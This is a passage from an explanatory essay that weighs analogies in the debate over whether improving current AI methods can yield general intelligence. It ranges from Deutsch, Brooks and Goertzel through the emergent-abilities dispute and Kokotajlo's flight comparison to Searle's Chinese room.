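The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, reaches a similar conclusion about improving present systems, although he is certain that an ordinary computer could run an AGI. He holds that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain. But in *Creative blocks* (2012), an essay for *Aeon*, he argued that what distinguishes human brains is qualitatively different from everything else that programs do, and that nobody can specify it in the usual way. He compared people who expect to create an AGI without understanding in detail how it works to people who expect skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough.

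In the abridged version published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch wrote that AGI research had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He knew that chess programs and search engines had improved enormously, but did not count this as progress towards AGI. He thinks general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and that these programs created none.

This follows from a theory of knowledge that Deutsch takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. On Popper's view, people get explanations by conjecture and criticism. They guess, look for what is wrong with the guess, and guess again. Deutsch rejects the common view that we learn by induction, which means observing that something keeps happening and inferring that it will continue. He saw the year begin with 19 on thousands of consecutive days, yet was not surprised when it began with 20, because his expectations came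 from an explanation of how calendars work.

Even copying somebody requires guessing what each of their actions is for. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives the example of an onlooker who wants to imitate a person cutting a groove in some wood and putting dry kindling in it. Bayes' rule can help the onlooker choose between guesses, but Deutsch points out that it cannot supply a guess that nobody has made yet.

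If you want a program that converts temperatures, you can write down the correct outputs and test the program against them. But if you want one that explains dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, you would have to create the acceptable explanations yourself before you could list them, and the program would have nothing new to find. Deutsch concludes from the theory that, to build an AGI, programmers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Modern machine learning is also based on that technique, so his argument covers far more than the programs of 2012.

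He goes further and claims that progress in AI has run in the opposite direction from AGI. He says that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design came from confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a win. An AGI could decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. Chess programs cannot consider either option, and their makers improved them by ruling such things out. The summary of *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk listed under Deutsch and Siskin, states that, as a computer program, AI is the opposite of AGI.

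Deutsch also attacks the common practice of measuring progress by how long a program can fool judges in the Turing test. In this test, a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Deutsch sees no reason to expect a program that fools judges for ten minutes to be closer to thinking than one that fools them for five. That time measures how long the judge stays unsure, and a programmer could increase it without having any idea how to make a program think.

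### Objections to Deutsch's theory

In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several readers thought Deutsch had underrated statistical learning. A program that had seen only dates beginning with 19 would expect another 19, but one that had also been given data about numbers, language and much else, as people are, might learn how years work and correctly predict the 20. Another reader asked why a program could not generate hypotheses at random and test them against the evidence, which would be a crude form of conjecture and criticism. Someone replied that there are far too many possible hypotheses to test, so the program would need a way to find reasonable ones quickly.

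*Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, makes a related complaint against Popper, that he explains how to discard bad hypotheses but not how to decide which ones to consider. This is a real gap in Popper's theory, but it weakens Deutsch's argument less than it might seem to, because Deutsch says that an idea is missing and that present programmers do not know what it is. The missing idea may be one that explains where good guesses come from.

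Evolution is a bigger difficulty for Deutsch's comparison with skyscrapers. He calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought beginning, and it happened without a theory of how thinking works. So the comparison cannot be right if it means that nobody could ever produce general intelligence without understanding it first. When he considers evolving an AGI in a virtual environment, he objects mainly that it would cause vast suffering, not that it would fail. This leaves a narrower claim, that training programs to meet objectives chosen in advance will not produce an AGI. Deutsch argues for this with chess programs, where the goal and the permitted moves are both fixed, and it is less obvious how far the argument extends to systems with broader training.

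Deutsch is nevertheless not pessimistic about when AGI will arrive. He thinks it plausible that "just a single idea" stands between us and AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. He reasons that humans can create explanations and apes, in his view, cannot, so whatever makes the difference must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A LessWrong reader gave a good reply. Suppose intelligence needs four ingredients, A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees have the first three. Then humans differ from chimpanzees only by D, but a programmer who starts with none of them needs all four.

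### Brooks's aircraft and rockets

Rodney Brooks's *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020) gives the most detailed version of the comparison. Brooks, a roboticist, says he usually predicts that human-level AI will take ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic expert in a survey predicts. He calls his analogy a more sophisticated version of the story that longer and longer ladders will not get us to the Moon. He admits that he already believed improving present systems would not lead to AGI before he found the analogy.

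In his analogy, AI research from 1956 onward corresponds to the balloons, tethered kites and gliders that first got people into the air. Around 2010, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, played the role of the engine that was light and powerful enough for powered flight.

Brooks means the comparison with early aircraft as high praise. Within two decades aircraft had a major impact on war, and they then sped up business by carrying letters of credit and receipts around the globe. Later they carried tourists and bluefin tuna. He expects present AI to have effects on that scale. He also expects the technology to change radically, as aviation did. People no longer rely on 1910 aeroplanes, and no modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903. He thinks deep learning will also look quaint once something better has replaced it.

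In Brooks's analogy, human-level intelligence is on the Moon, and he thinks that a hundred years of improving the basic architecture of current AI will not get us there. Aeroplanes and rockets share some technology, but rockets depend on different principles. A wing gets its lift from air, and an aircraft engine needs air to burn its fuel, so neither works in space. A rocket carries its own oxidiser and pushes itself forward by expelling exhaust. Doubling an aeroplane's speed several times would solve neither problem.

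Brooks's most interesting addition concerns how little anyone knows about the difficulty of the trip. A planet's mass grows with the cube of its radius *R*, if its density stays the same, while gravity at the surface weakens with the square of the distance from the centre:

surface gravity ∝ *R*³ / *R*² = *R*

An Earth twice as wide would therefore have twice the gravity, and Brooks thinks that chemical rockets probably could not get people into orbit from it. The rocket equation shows how steeply the difficulty rises. If a rocket has to gain speed *v*, and its exhaust leaves at speed *u*, then

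mass at launch / mass at the end = e^(*v*/*u*)

A low orbit around Earth requires a speed of about 7.9 kilometres per second, and the exhaust of a good hydrogen engine leaves at about 4.4. Ignoring air resistance, the rocket has to weigh about 6 times as much at launch as when it reaches orbit. For planets of the same density, the speed needed for orbit grows in proportion to the radius, so this ratio rises to about 36 on a planet twice as wide as Earth and about 1,300 on one four times as wide.

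Brooks says that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with Earth's gravity. AI researchers are now in the same position, because they do not know what technology human-level intelligence needs. Evans later made the same point with the Apollo programme.

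This is an equally good argument against confident early and late dates for AGI, because if nobody knows how deep the gravity well is, it might be shallow. Brooks's analogy therefore does not support his conclusion that human-level intelligence will stay out of reach "for a long, long time". A commenter on his post also objected that the space between Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas there may be many useful partial minds between present AI and a human one. The commenter preferred a comparison with chemists, who learned step by step to make organic molecules that people had once thought required a vital force.

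Kokotajlo used the same history of aviation, and even the same engine statistic, to argue that transformative AI may be close. He and Brooks hardly disagree about aircraft, but Kokotajlo compares powered flight to the goal, while Brooks compares it to what deep learning has already achieved and puts the goal 240,000 miles further on. No fact about aviation could settle which comparison is right.

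### The core AGI hypothesis

In 2014, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called the critics' main assumption the core AGI hypothesis. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, restates it as the claim that creating and studying systems with broad scope and strong powers of generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. He helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" through a book of research papers in 2005 and a series of conferences that began in 2006.

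He reports that most researchers at those conferences worked on some version of this hypothesis. Many of the people whom deep learning later attracted to AGI think instead that gradually improving current networks will probably lead to it. Goertzel says the field has nothing resembling a consensus on the question.

A single large language model can write verse, explain tax law and fix computer code, which seems to be a problem for the hypothesis. Goertzel responds by replacing the word "narrow" with "closed-scope". In 2023 he described these models as confined to a subset of the tasks that people had already illustrated on the internet. That range is far wider than any one person's, so the models did not seem narrow to their users. But he argued that it is still closed, because it depends on what people knew and could do when the training data was collected. Much of the internet is about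 things that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago, and people had to work those things out without an internet to explain them.

He tied many weaknesses of the models of 2023 to their basic design, including making things up, losing their way in long chains of reasoning and showing little initiative. He compared the models with a standard account of the human mind, which divides it into interacting parts such as working memory and separate long-term memories for facts and skills. He concluded that incremental improvement of language models was not a viable way to reach human-level AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expressed a similar view when he called large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

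Goertzel's conclusion has two qualifications that the popular images lack. He limits it to the amounts of computing power that people could realistically obtain, and he allows that language models could be significant parts of an AGI that also uses other ideas. A skyscraper, by contrast, could not be a significant part of an aircraft. If Goertzel is right, work on language models may be useful progress toward AGI even though it could never be enough by itself.

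The hypothesis also does not specify what the qualitative difference is. Goertzel notes that researchers who accept the hypothesis have pursued various more specific ideas about the difference. Without one of those ideas, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis.

### The argument in steps

Another image makes the common pattern especially clear. Axbom (2023), in *He had me at "egg"*, quotes the computer scientist Alan Blackwell, who writes in his book *Moral Codes* that some people compare hopes for AGI to expecting an aeroplane to lay an egg if it flies fast enough. Birds do both, but flying faster has nothing to do with laying eggs. Blackwell's targets are people who expect more powerful learning algorithms to acquire emotion and consciousness, so his image is mostly about a difference in nature. It still has the same structure as the others:

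| Comparison | What increases | What the goal also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing a tree to reach the Moon | height | a means of travelling through space |
| Building a skyscraper that flies | height | lift |
| Flying an aeroplane to the Moon | speed and range | an engine that works without air |
| Flying an aeroplane until it lays an egg | speed | a reproductive system |

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

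1. The progress that people report is an increase in some quantity, such as the number of tasks a system can do or its scores on tests.
2. General intelligence requires a further principle, and the methods that increase this quantity do not supply it.
3. So these methods will not produce general intelligence, however far people take them.
4. So the progress made with them so far is no evidence that AGI is getting nearer.

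The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2. The premise is beyond dispute in the table's examples, since everyone knows that a skyscraper has no wings. In AI, the two sides disagree about it, and the critics also disagree with each other about what is missing. Dreyfus thought it was a different sort of computer. Deutsch thinks that an ordinary computer will do and that the missing idea is philosophical, while Goertzel wants a different architecture. Brooks says he does not know. They could all be right that something is missing, but none of them can identify it as clearly as an engineer can identify the lack of air in space.

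Bar-Hillel's point requires much less. It holds if AI researchers' early successes would have been likely whether or not they had a principle, so he did not have to show that they lacked one. Such successes are weak evidence, like the drawn curtains at the neighbour's house. They count for a little, since a method that failed at everything would be less promising, but they are far from enough to justify Simon's confidence.

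Successes that critics had thought the method could not deliver would be much stronger evidence. In 2015 Goertzel wrote that nobody had yet shown how to achieve abstract reasoning or complex language processing with a purely "emergentist" system, one in which such abilities arise from simpler processes, as in a neural network. By 2023 he accepted that this was no longer true of language, because large language models handled it quite well, but he still held the core AGI hypothesis.

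## The case that steady improvement can produce something different in kind

The critics' argument depends on the premise that improving a method cannot supply whatever new principle AGI needs. But physics offers clear cases in which more of the same thing behaves in a new way, and Alan Turing used one of them in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On this view, someone can put an idea into a machine and get a brief response before it goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing suggested a second comparison, with an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor.

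Turing compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron that enters a small pile splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, but the disturbance soon dies away. In a large enough pile, it keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical, so a single idea could lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a machine supercritical.

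The arithmetic shows why size matters so much. If each neutron leads on average to *k* further neutrons, and *k* is less than 1, then one neutron from outside produces a total, counting itself, of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit. Engineers can raise *k* by adding more of the same uranium and graphite, because a bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. At the critical size, the reaction sustains itself instead of dying out, even though the pile contains no new ingredient.

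Turing's comparison with an atomic pile is a good counterexample to the claim that more of the same can never make a difference in kind. It is much less useful as evidence that machines will go critical. A pile of lead never does, however big it is, because lead atoms do not sustain a chain reaction. The comparison does not show whether present AI methods are like uranium or like lead, and Turing offered it only as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

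A threshold can also be predicted. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear pile in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutron count as they added layers. The count rose faster and faster, but its reciprocal fell steadily towards zero, and the team used the reciprocal to predict which layer would make the pile critical. They could do this because they had a theory of the chain reaction inside the pile.

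### More is different

A phase transition is an abrupt physical change, such as melting. Ice that warms from −20°C to −1°C is still ice, but one more degree starts to turn it into a liquid. The water molecules stay the same, but they are no longer locked into a crystal.

The physicist Philip Anderson gave this idea its slogan in the title of his 1972 essay, "More Is Different". According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Anderson held that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that we cannot understand them by analysing the components one at a time. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) call a large system "different" in this sense when it allows a new and much shorter description that still predicts what it will do. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from its pressure and total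 mass, without knowing the position of every molecule.

Krakauer and his co-authors point out that a difference in kind can arise gradually. A test score can also jump without any new organisation behind it. People arguing about language models have often taken a sudden jump as the sign of a new kind of ability.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) brought Anderson's idea into the debate about AI. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. It collected dozens of examples. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) got 1% of answers right on one test of three-digit addition, while one with 13 billion got 8% and one with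 175 billion got 80%.

A telling example is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than guessing even at its largest size. Its developers suspected its architecture or training objective, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google then built PaLM, a much larger model of the same type as GPT-3, and it beat guessing without that change. It's only one test, but it shows how easily even people who know a system well can mistake a lack of scale for a flaw in the design.

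Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 50 steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes are independent of one another. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
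|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

On a 50-step task, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% adds an average of four and a half correct steps, but it makes completing the whole task more than a hundred times as likely. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A system with 90% accuracy will fail all of 100 such tasks about 60% of the time, and researchers may well conclude that it has no ability at all.

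Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether scoring methods could explain apparent jumps in ability, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they gave credit only for a perfect answer, performance jumped as the models got larger. When they measured how much of each answer was wrong, the same answers showed smooth improvement. They also added more questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

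Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. In six of their examples, small models got better at predicting the right answer while their test scores stayed near chance. But this improvement did not let the researchers predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, therefore seems to have gone too far with the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" in its account of the reply. We can use a smooth curve to predict when an ability will arrive only if we know how far along the curve the ability lies, and nobody knows that for AGI.

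### Why smooth progress can still matter

This reply weakens the defenders' claim that abilities arrive without warning, but not their claim that steady improvement can turn a useless system into a useful one. Many tasks are all or nothing, and a mathematician, for example, would be right to give no credit to a proof with one false step.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same arithmetic into an argument for continued scaling. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it can complete with probability *s* has about

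*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. For an even chance of success, that is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The last improvement is less than one percentage point, and on a test of single steps it would look like progress grinding to a halt.

Real models did not behave quite so neatly in their experiment. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word after another and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy got worse as the task went on. Even the best of them, working without written-out reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns. One cause was that a model became more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier mistakes. Making the models bigger did not fix this. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and one of them,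 GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

That result supports both sides a little. Larger models could complete longer tasks, as the defenders would expect. But one important failure went away only when models began reasoning before answering, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a new principle or an improvement to the old one.

The calculation also assumes that the system has some chance at every step. If a 50-step task includes one step that the system never gets right, its chance of success is zero, even if it does the other 49 perfectly. Deutsch in effect argues that creating a new explanation is such a step for present programs. The defenders need evidence about that step, because compounding gains on the others don't show that programs can do it.

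### Evidence since the dispute

Later work suggests that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. Du and colleagues compared models by training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, rather than by size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports their finding that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain value, and that smoother scoring does not remove the turning point.

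There is also evidence of sudden change inside the networks. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which Olsson and colleagues followed 34 language models through training. After training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or pieces of text, every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. The improvement coincided with the formation of "induction heads", small mechanisms that find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again.

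Nobody programmed the induction heads, a new mechanism that formed as the researchers continued the same training procedure. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that more of the same training can only strengthen what a network already does. The counterexample is modest, since copying a pattern from earlier in a text is a long way from general intelligence. The change also occurred in small models, so it does not show that very large ones will change in further unexpected ways.

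*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports similar abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, which harsh scoring could not have caused. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a wider review, concludes that sharp transitions occur on continuous measures, but that researchers still cannot tell which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

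Krakauer and his co-authors accept that language models may have emergent capabilities, but say that emergent *intelligence* is unproven. In their view, intelligence means doing more with less, as a mathematician does by applying a few ideas to many problems. A huge collection of calculators could outperform the mathematician at arithmetic without being intelligent in this sense. Someone who defines AGI by the range of things a system can do need not accept this standard. Under that definition, a system that did everything people can do would count as AGI even if it were inefficient.

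### Birds and aircraft

Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* answers sceptics who cite the brain's complexity, partly through a dialogue between Longs, who expects AGI to take a long time, and Shorty, who does not. Longs points out that brains grow new neurons, recover from damage and learn from little data, and that nobody fully understands how. Kokotajlo sets these objections beside matching ones somebody could have made about flying machines. Birds grow new feathers, recover from injuries and soar for long distances without flapping, and people did not understand that either. Engineers built aircraft anyway, and left out most of what makes a bird complicated.

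Flight shows that a natural design's complexity does not prove that its function is hard to engineer. This removes one reason to think AGI is far off, but it does not show that AGI is near. Similarly, if you learn that rain never delays the post, you lose one reason to expect a parcel to be late, but you have not learned that anyone has posted it.

He also says a sceptic could make a better argument by naming a feature of the brain, showing that AGI needs it, and showing that engineers will not find it soon after they can train networks of the right size for long enough. He thinks learning from little data is a serious candidate. But he suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about birds' energy efficiency and flight control. Aircraft turned out not to need a bird's efficiency, and engineers worked out control fairly quickly once they had good engines.

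Kokotajlo claims that extra power makes it easier to find a design that works, because the design can be cruder. He doesn't claim that scale can make every design work. A hundred times more engine power would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work, for example.

One reader replied with nuclear fusion. The Sun proves that sustained fusion is possible, and physicists have long known that temperature and pressure are crucial, so Shorty's reasoning would seem to predict fusion power stations soon afterwards. Yet after some seventy years of research, no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public. An analogy with fusion instead of flight would therefore have given a pessimistic lesson.

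The reply is fair, but fusion may not be the best example. Another reader argued that fusion has been slow mainly because reactors have not yet reached the conditions they need, which is what Shorty would expect. That reader proposed the harder case of tiny machines that copy themselves as living cells do. Even if engineers could place every atom in a cubic millimetre of matter, they would not know where to put them, so more of the key resource would not make up for the lack of understanding.

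The dispute is over whether computing power in AI is more like engine power or more like the ability to place atoms. Kokotajlo thinks it is like engine power, because researchers can use computers to test many AI designs automatically, and because larger networks can learn more. These reasons would be just as good if nobody had ever built an aeroplane, so the history of flight adds little to them. Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. This counts against the comparison, because it may mean flight is the easier problem.

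*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison to make a point against AI. An aeroplane flies by different mechanisms from a bird, so it does not explain how birds fly. The paper argues that language models likewise do not explain human thought, even when they predict human behaviour well. Kokotajlo could agree with all of this, because an aeroplane can carry passengers without explaining how birds fly.

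### From apes to humans

The evolution of the human brain is a more direct comparison, because it did produce general intelligence. A chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons and a human about 86 billion. The two lineages separated a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, and one of them went on to develop science and walk on the Moon. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky infers that fairly modest changes to a brain can enormously increase what it can do, and that AI could improve just as abruptly.

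Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputes the inference. He argues that evolution did not select for the abilities that made humans so successful until quite late, so the change looks sudden partly because the selection pressure changed. AI developers always aim for useful systems, so he expects their progress to be smoother. Others attribute much of human success to culture. Once people could learn reliably from one another, each generation could build on what the last had learned, so a small change in individual brains could have had a very large effect.

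An African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a human, so intelligence must also depend on how neurons are organised. Human evolution shows that general intelligence can arise in small steps. It does not show how much of the difference between humans and other animals came from extra size and how much from changes in design, and the incremental claim about AI depends on those relative contributions.

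Turing thought people could improve on evolution's method. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, then trying another and keeping whichever learned better. The machine's structure would correspond to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing expected this to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

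The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks even this gives evolution too large a role. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he considers it unlikely that an automated search will design an entire AGI, much as evolution designed the brain, while its makers have little idea how it works. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, then built and tested prototypes, rather than breeding generations of machines and keeping the best fliers.

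Byrnes adds that people wrote all the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Automated search is good at producing things that are very complicated but need little computing power to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, has fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that programmers write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training of a network, and an adult to the trained network.

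Byrnes's objection is about how people will build AGI, and he does not doubt that they can. But if he is right, the comparison with evolution gives little support to the incremental claim. He expects AGI to need learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet, just as language models needed the transformer, the network design they use. Induction heads slightly complicate his view, because they help a model learn from its context and training produced them without a programmer designing them. He acknowledges that GPT-3 learns in something like this way, but doubts that it is the right sort of learning for AGI.

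### Deutsch's jump to universality

Some of the best examples of small improvements producing very large results come from Deutsch, who also compared hopes for AGI to hopes for a flying skyscraper. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) describes what he calls the jump to universality, in which people improve a system gradually until it suddenly becomes able to do everything within some domain.

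Early scribes drew a picture for each word, and had only the pictures they needed for purposes such as inventories and tax records. A new word required a new picture. Some scribes then began to use pictures for their sounds. In Deutsch's English example, you could write "treason" by drawing a tree and the sun. Rules based on sound eventually led to alphabets, in which a couple of dozen letters can spell every word in a language, including words nobody has coined yet.

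Numbers have a similar history. The Romans had symbols for 1, 5, 10 and so on up to 1,000, so a large enough number required either a very long string of symbols or a new symbol. In the Indian system that most people use today, the value of a digit depends on its place, so ten digits can express any whole number. Deutsch thinks the people who made such improvements were usually trying to solve a smaller problem, and that universality came as a by-product.

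Deutsch can consistently believe in sudden jumps and still deny, as in his skyscraper comparison, that making a building taller will make it fly. The jump to universality came from a new rule, even though the rule was small and easy to adopt. Adding symbols, like adding storeys, would not have produced it. A thousandth picture would not have made a writing system universal, and a Roman symbol for 10,000 would not have made the numerals universal.

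Deutsch's comparison also includes the claim that an AGI's makers would first have to understand how it works. Human evolution already counts against this claim, and so do his own examples. The scribes had no theory of universal writing systems, and the genetic code, which he also counts as an example, became universal before there was anyone to understand it. He could answer that a scribe who writes words by their sounds at least understands that rule, and that the ability to create explanations is much harder to discover by accident. That may be true, but the history of writing can't confirm how difficult that discovery is.

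A neural network also differs from a skyscraper because training can change the procedures it uses, as the sudden appearance of induction heads shows, while adding a storey does not change the principles on which the building stands. More training can therefore sometimes supply a new rule as well as more symbols. It is still unclear whether training could supply the rule that Deutsch thinks is missing. He would say that it cannot as long as programmers choose the objective in advance.

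## Whether any computer could have general intelligence

Deutsch and most of his critics assume that a computer could run an AGI with the right program. The philosopher John Searle argued that no program by itself could give a computer a mind. His Chinese room thought experiment is one of the best-known arguments in the philosophy of AI. He and his opponents debated it largely by analogy, comparing minds with storms, arithmetic and light.

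### The Chinese room

Searle introduced the argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not state this. Some researchers claimed that a program like this literally understood the story.

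Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips with Chinese writing. He follows the rules to match the characters by shape and pass other characters back. He does not know that the slips he receives are questions and the slips he returns are answers, as good as a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

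The most common objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the man, the rulebook and the slips of paper together may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the objection reply that his ignorance proves little. One computer can run two programs without either having access to the other's data, and the memorised program might similarly understand something that Searle does not.

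Other critics proposed a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining water pipes in place of the neurons. The man opens and shuts valves according to the rules until the right answer comes out, and Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese.

Searle denied only that running a program could give a machine the causal powers of a brain, which is a narrower conclusion than people often assume. He accepted that machines can think, because he thought that the brain is a machine and that it thinks. He also allowed that people might build an artificial thinker, provided it had the same causal powers as a brain.

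Searle's Chinese room argument gives no reason to expect a computer to perform worse than a person, because Searle stipulates that the room answers every question as well as a native speaker. If AGI means a system with the breadth of human ability, a computer as capable as the room could be an AGI even if it understood nothing. The argument counts against AGI only if intelligence is also defined to require understanding or a mind.

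### Storms and sums

Searle expected some readers to insist that a perfect simulation of understanding would be understanding. He replied that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us, so nobody should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

The standard answer is that some simulations actually do what they simulate. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 gets 42, and it really has added the numbers. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that the same can be true of anything that consists of processing information, including cognition. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests asking whether a property depends only on how a system's parts are organised. Addition does, since you can add with beads, gears or transistors, but wetness does not, because it depends on water.

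A simulated storm gets nothing wet, but a simulated sum gives a real answer, so a simulation sometimes has the properties of what it simulates and sometimes doesn't. Neither comparison is evidence about whether a computer could be intelligent unless someone first shows whether intelligence is more like the storm or the sum, which is the question in dispute.

The answer depends partly on what counts as AGI. A simulated storm produces only numbers that describe rain, but a translation program produces an actual translation. Much of what people do with their intelligence is like translation, since a proof, a diagnosis or a plan is just as good if it comes from a simulation. So if general intelligence is a range of abilities, it is much more like translation than like a storm. If it also requires conscious experience, the comparison is much less clear, because nobody knows whether experience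 depends only on how the brain is organised or also on what it is made of.

### The exchange of 1990

In January 1990 *Scientific American* published an article by Searle, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, beside a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, *Could a Machine Think?* Searle now set out his argument as three axioms and a conclusion. The Churchlands answered with a parallel argument about light:

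| | Searle on minds | The Churchlands' parallel on light |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Programs are formal: they handle symbols by their shape (syntax) | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Axiom 2 | Minds have contents: their thoughts are about something (semantics) | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax alone neither constitutes semantics nor is enough for it | Forces alone neither constitute luminance nor are enough for it |
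| Conclusion | Programs neither constitute minds nor are enough for them | Electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are enough for it |

The Churchlands imagine a critic making the argument about light in the 1860s, when James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light is an electromagnetic wave. To support the third axiom, the critic describes a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. If Maxwell is right, the moving magnet should produce electromagnetic waves, and therefore light. But the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that forces cannot produce light, however you move them.

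Maxwell was right, and the man in the dark room is producing electromagnetic waves, but he is waving the magnet far too slowly for anyone to see them. At three strokes a second, each wave is about 100,000 kilometres long. Waves of visible light are shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre, and to produce them he would have to move the magnet more than a hundred trillion times as fast. The Churchlands argued that the Chinese room might mislead us in the same way. A man shuffling slips of paper does not look as if he could produce understanding, but perhaps he is carrying out the right process on too small a scale and too slowly.

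Searle replied that the analogy fails. Physicists explain light by the physical properties of electromagnetic radiation, and they can trace its effects from the source to the eye. Formal symbols, he said, have no physical powers except to bring about the next step when a machine runs the program. Physicists in the 1860s still had much to learn about electromagnetism, but Searle held that we already know everything relevant about zeros and ones, so further research cannot reveal a hidden power to produce minds.

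This is the right kind of reply to an analogy, because Searle names a difference and explains why it matters. But he moves too quickly from claims about programs to claims about computers. A program written on paper has no interesting physical powers, while a computer running it is a physical object whose states cause one another, and it can steer a car. Chalmers makes this point with a parallel argument about cakes. Recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so it seems that carrying out a recipe cannot produce a cake. Searle could fairly answer that a cook also needs flour and that no recipe makes a cake out of sand, but this returns the argument to whether a mind depends on its material, as a cake does, or only on its organisation, as a sum does.

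A parallel argument can show that a way of reasoning is unreliable, but not that the original conclusion is false. For example, someone might argue that whales are mammals because they are very large. Whale sharks are also very large, and they are fish, so the argument fails even though whales are mammals.

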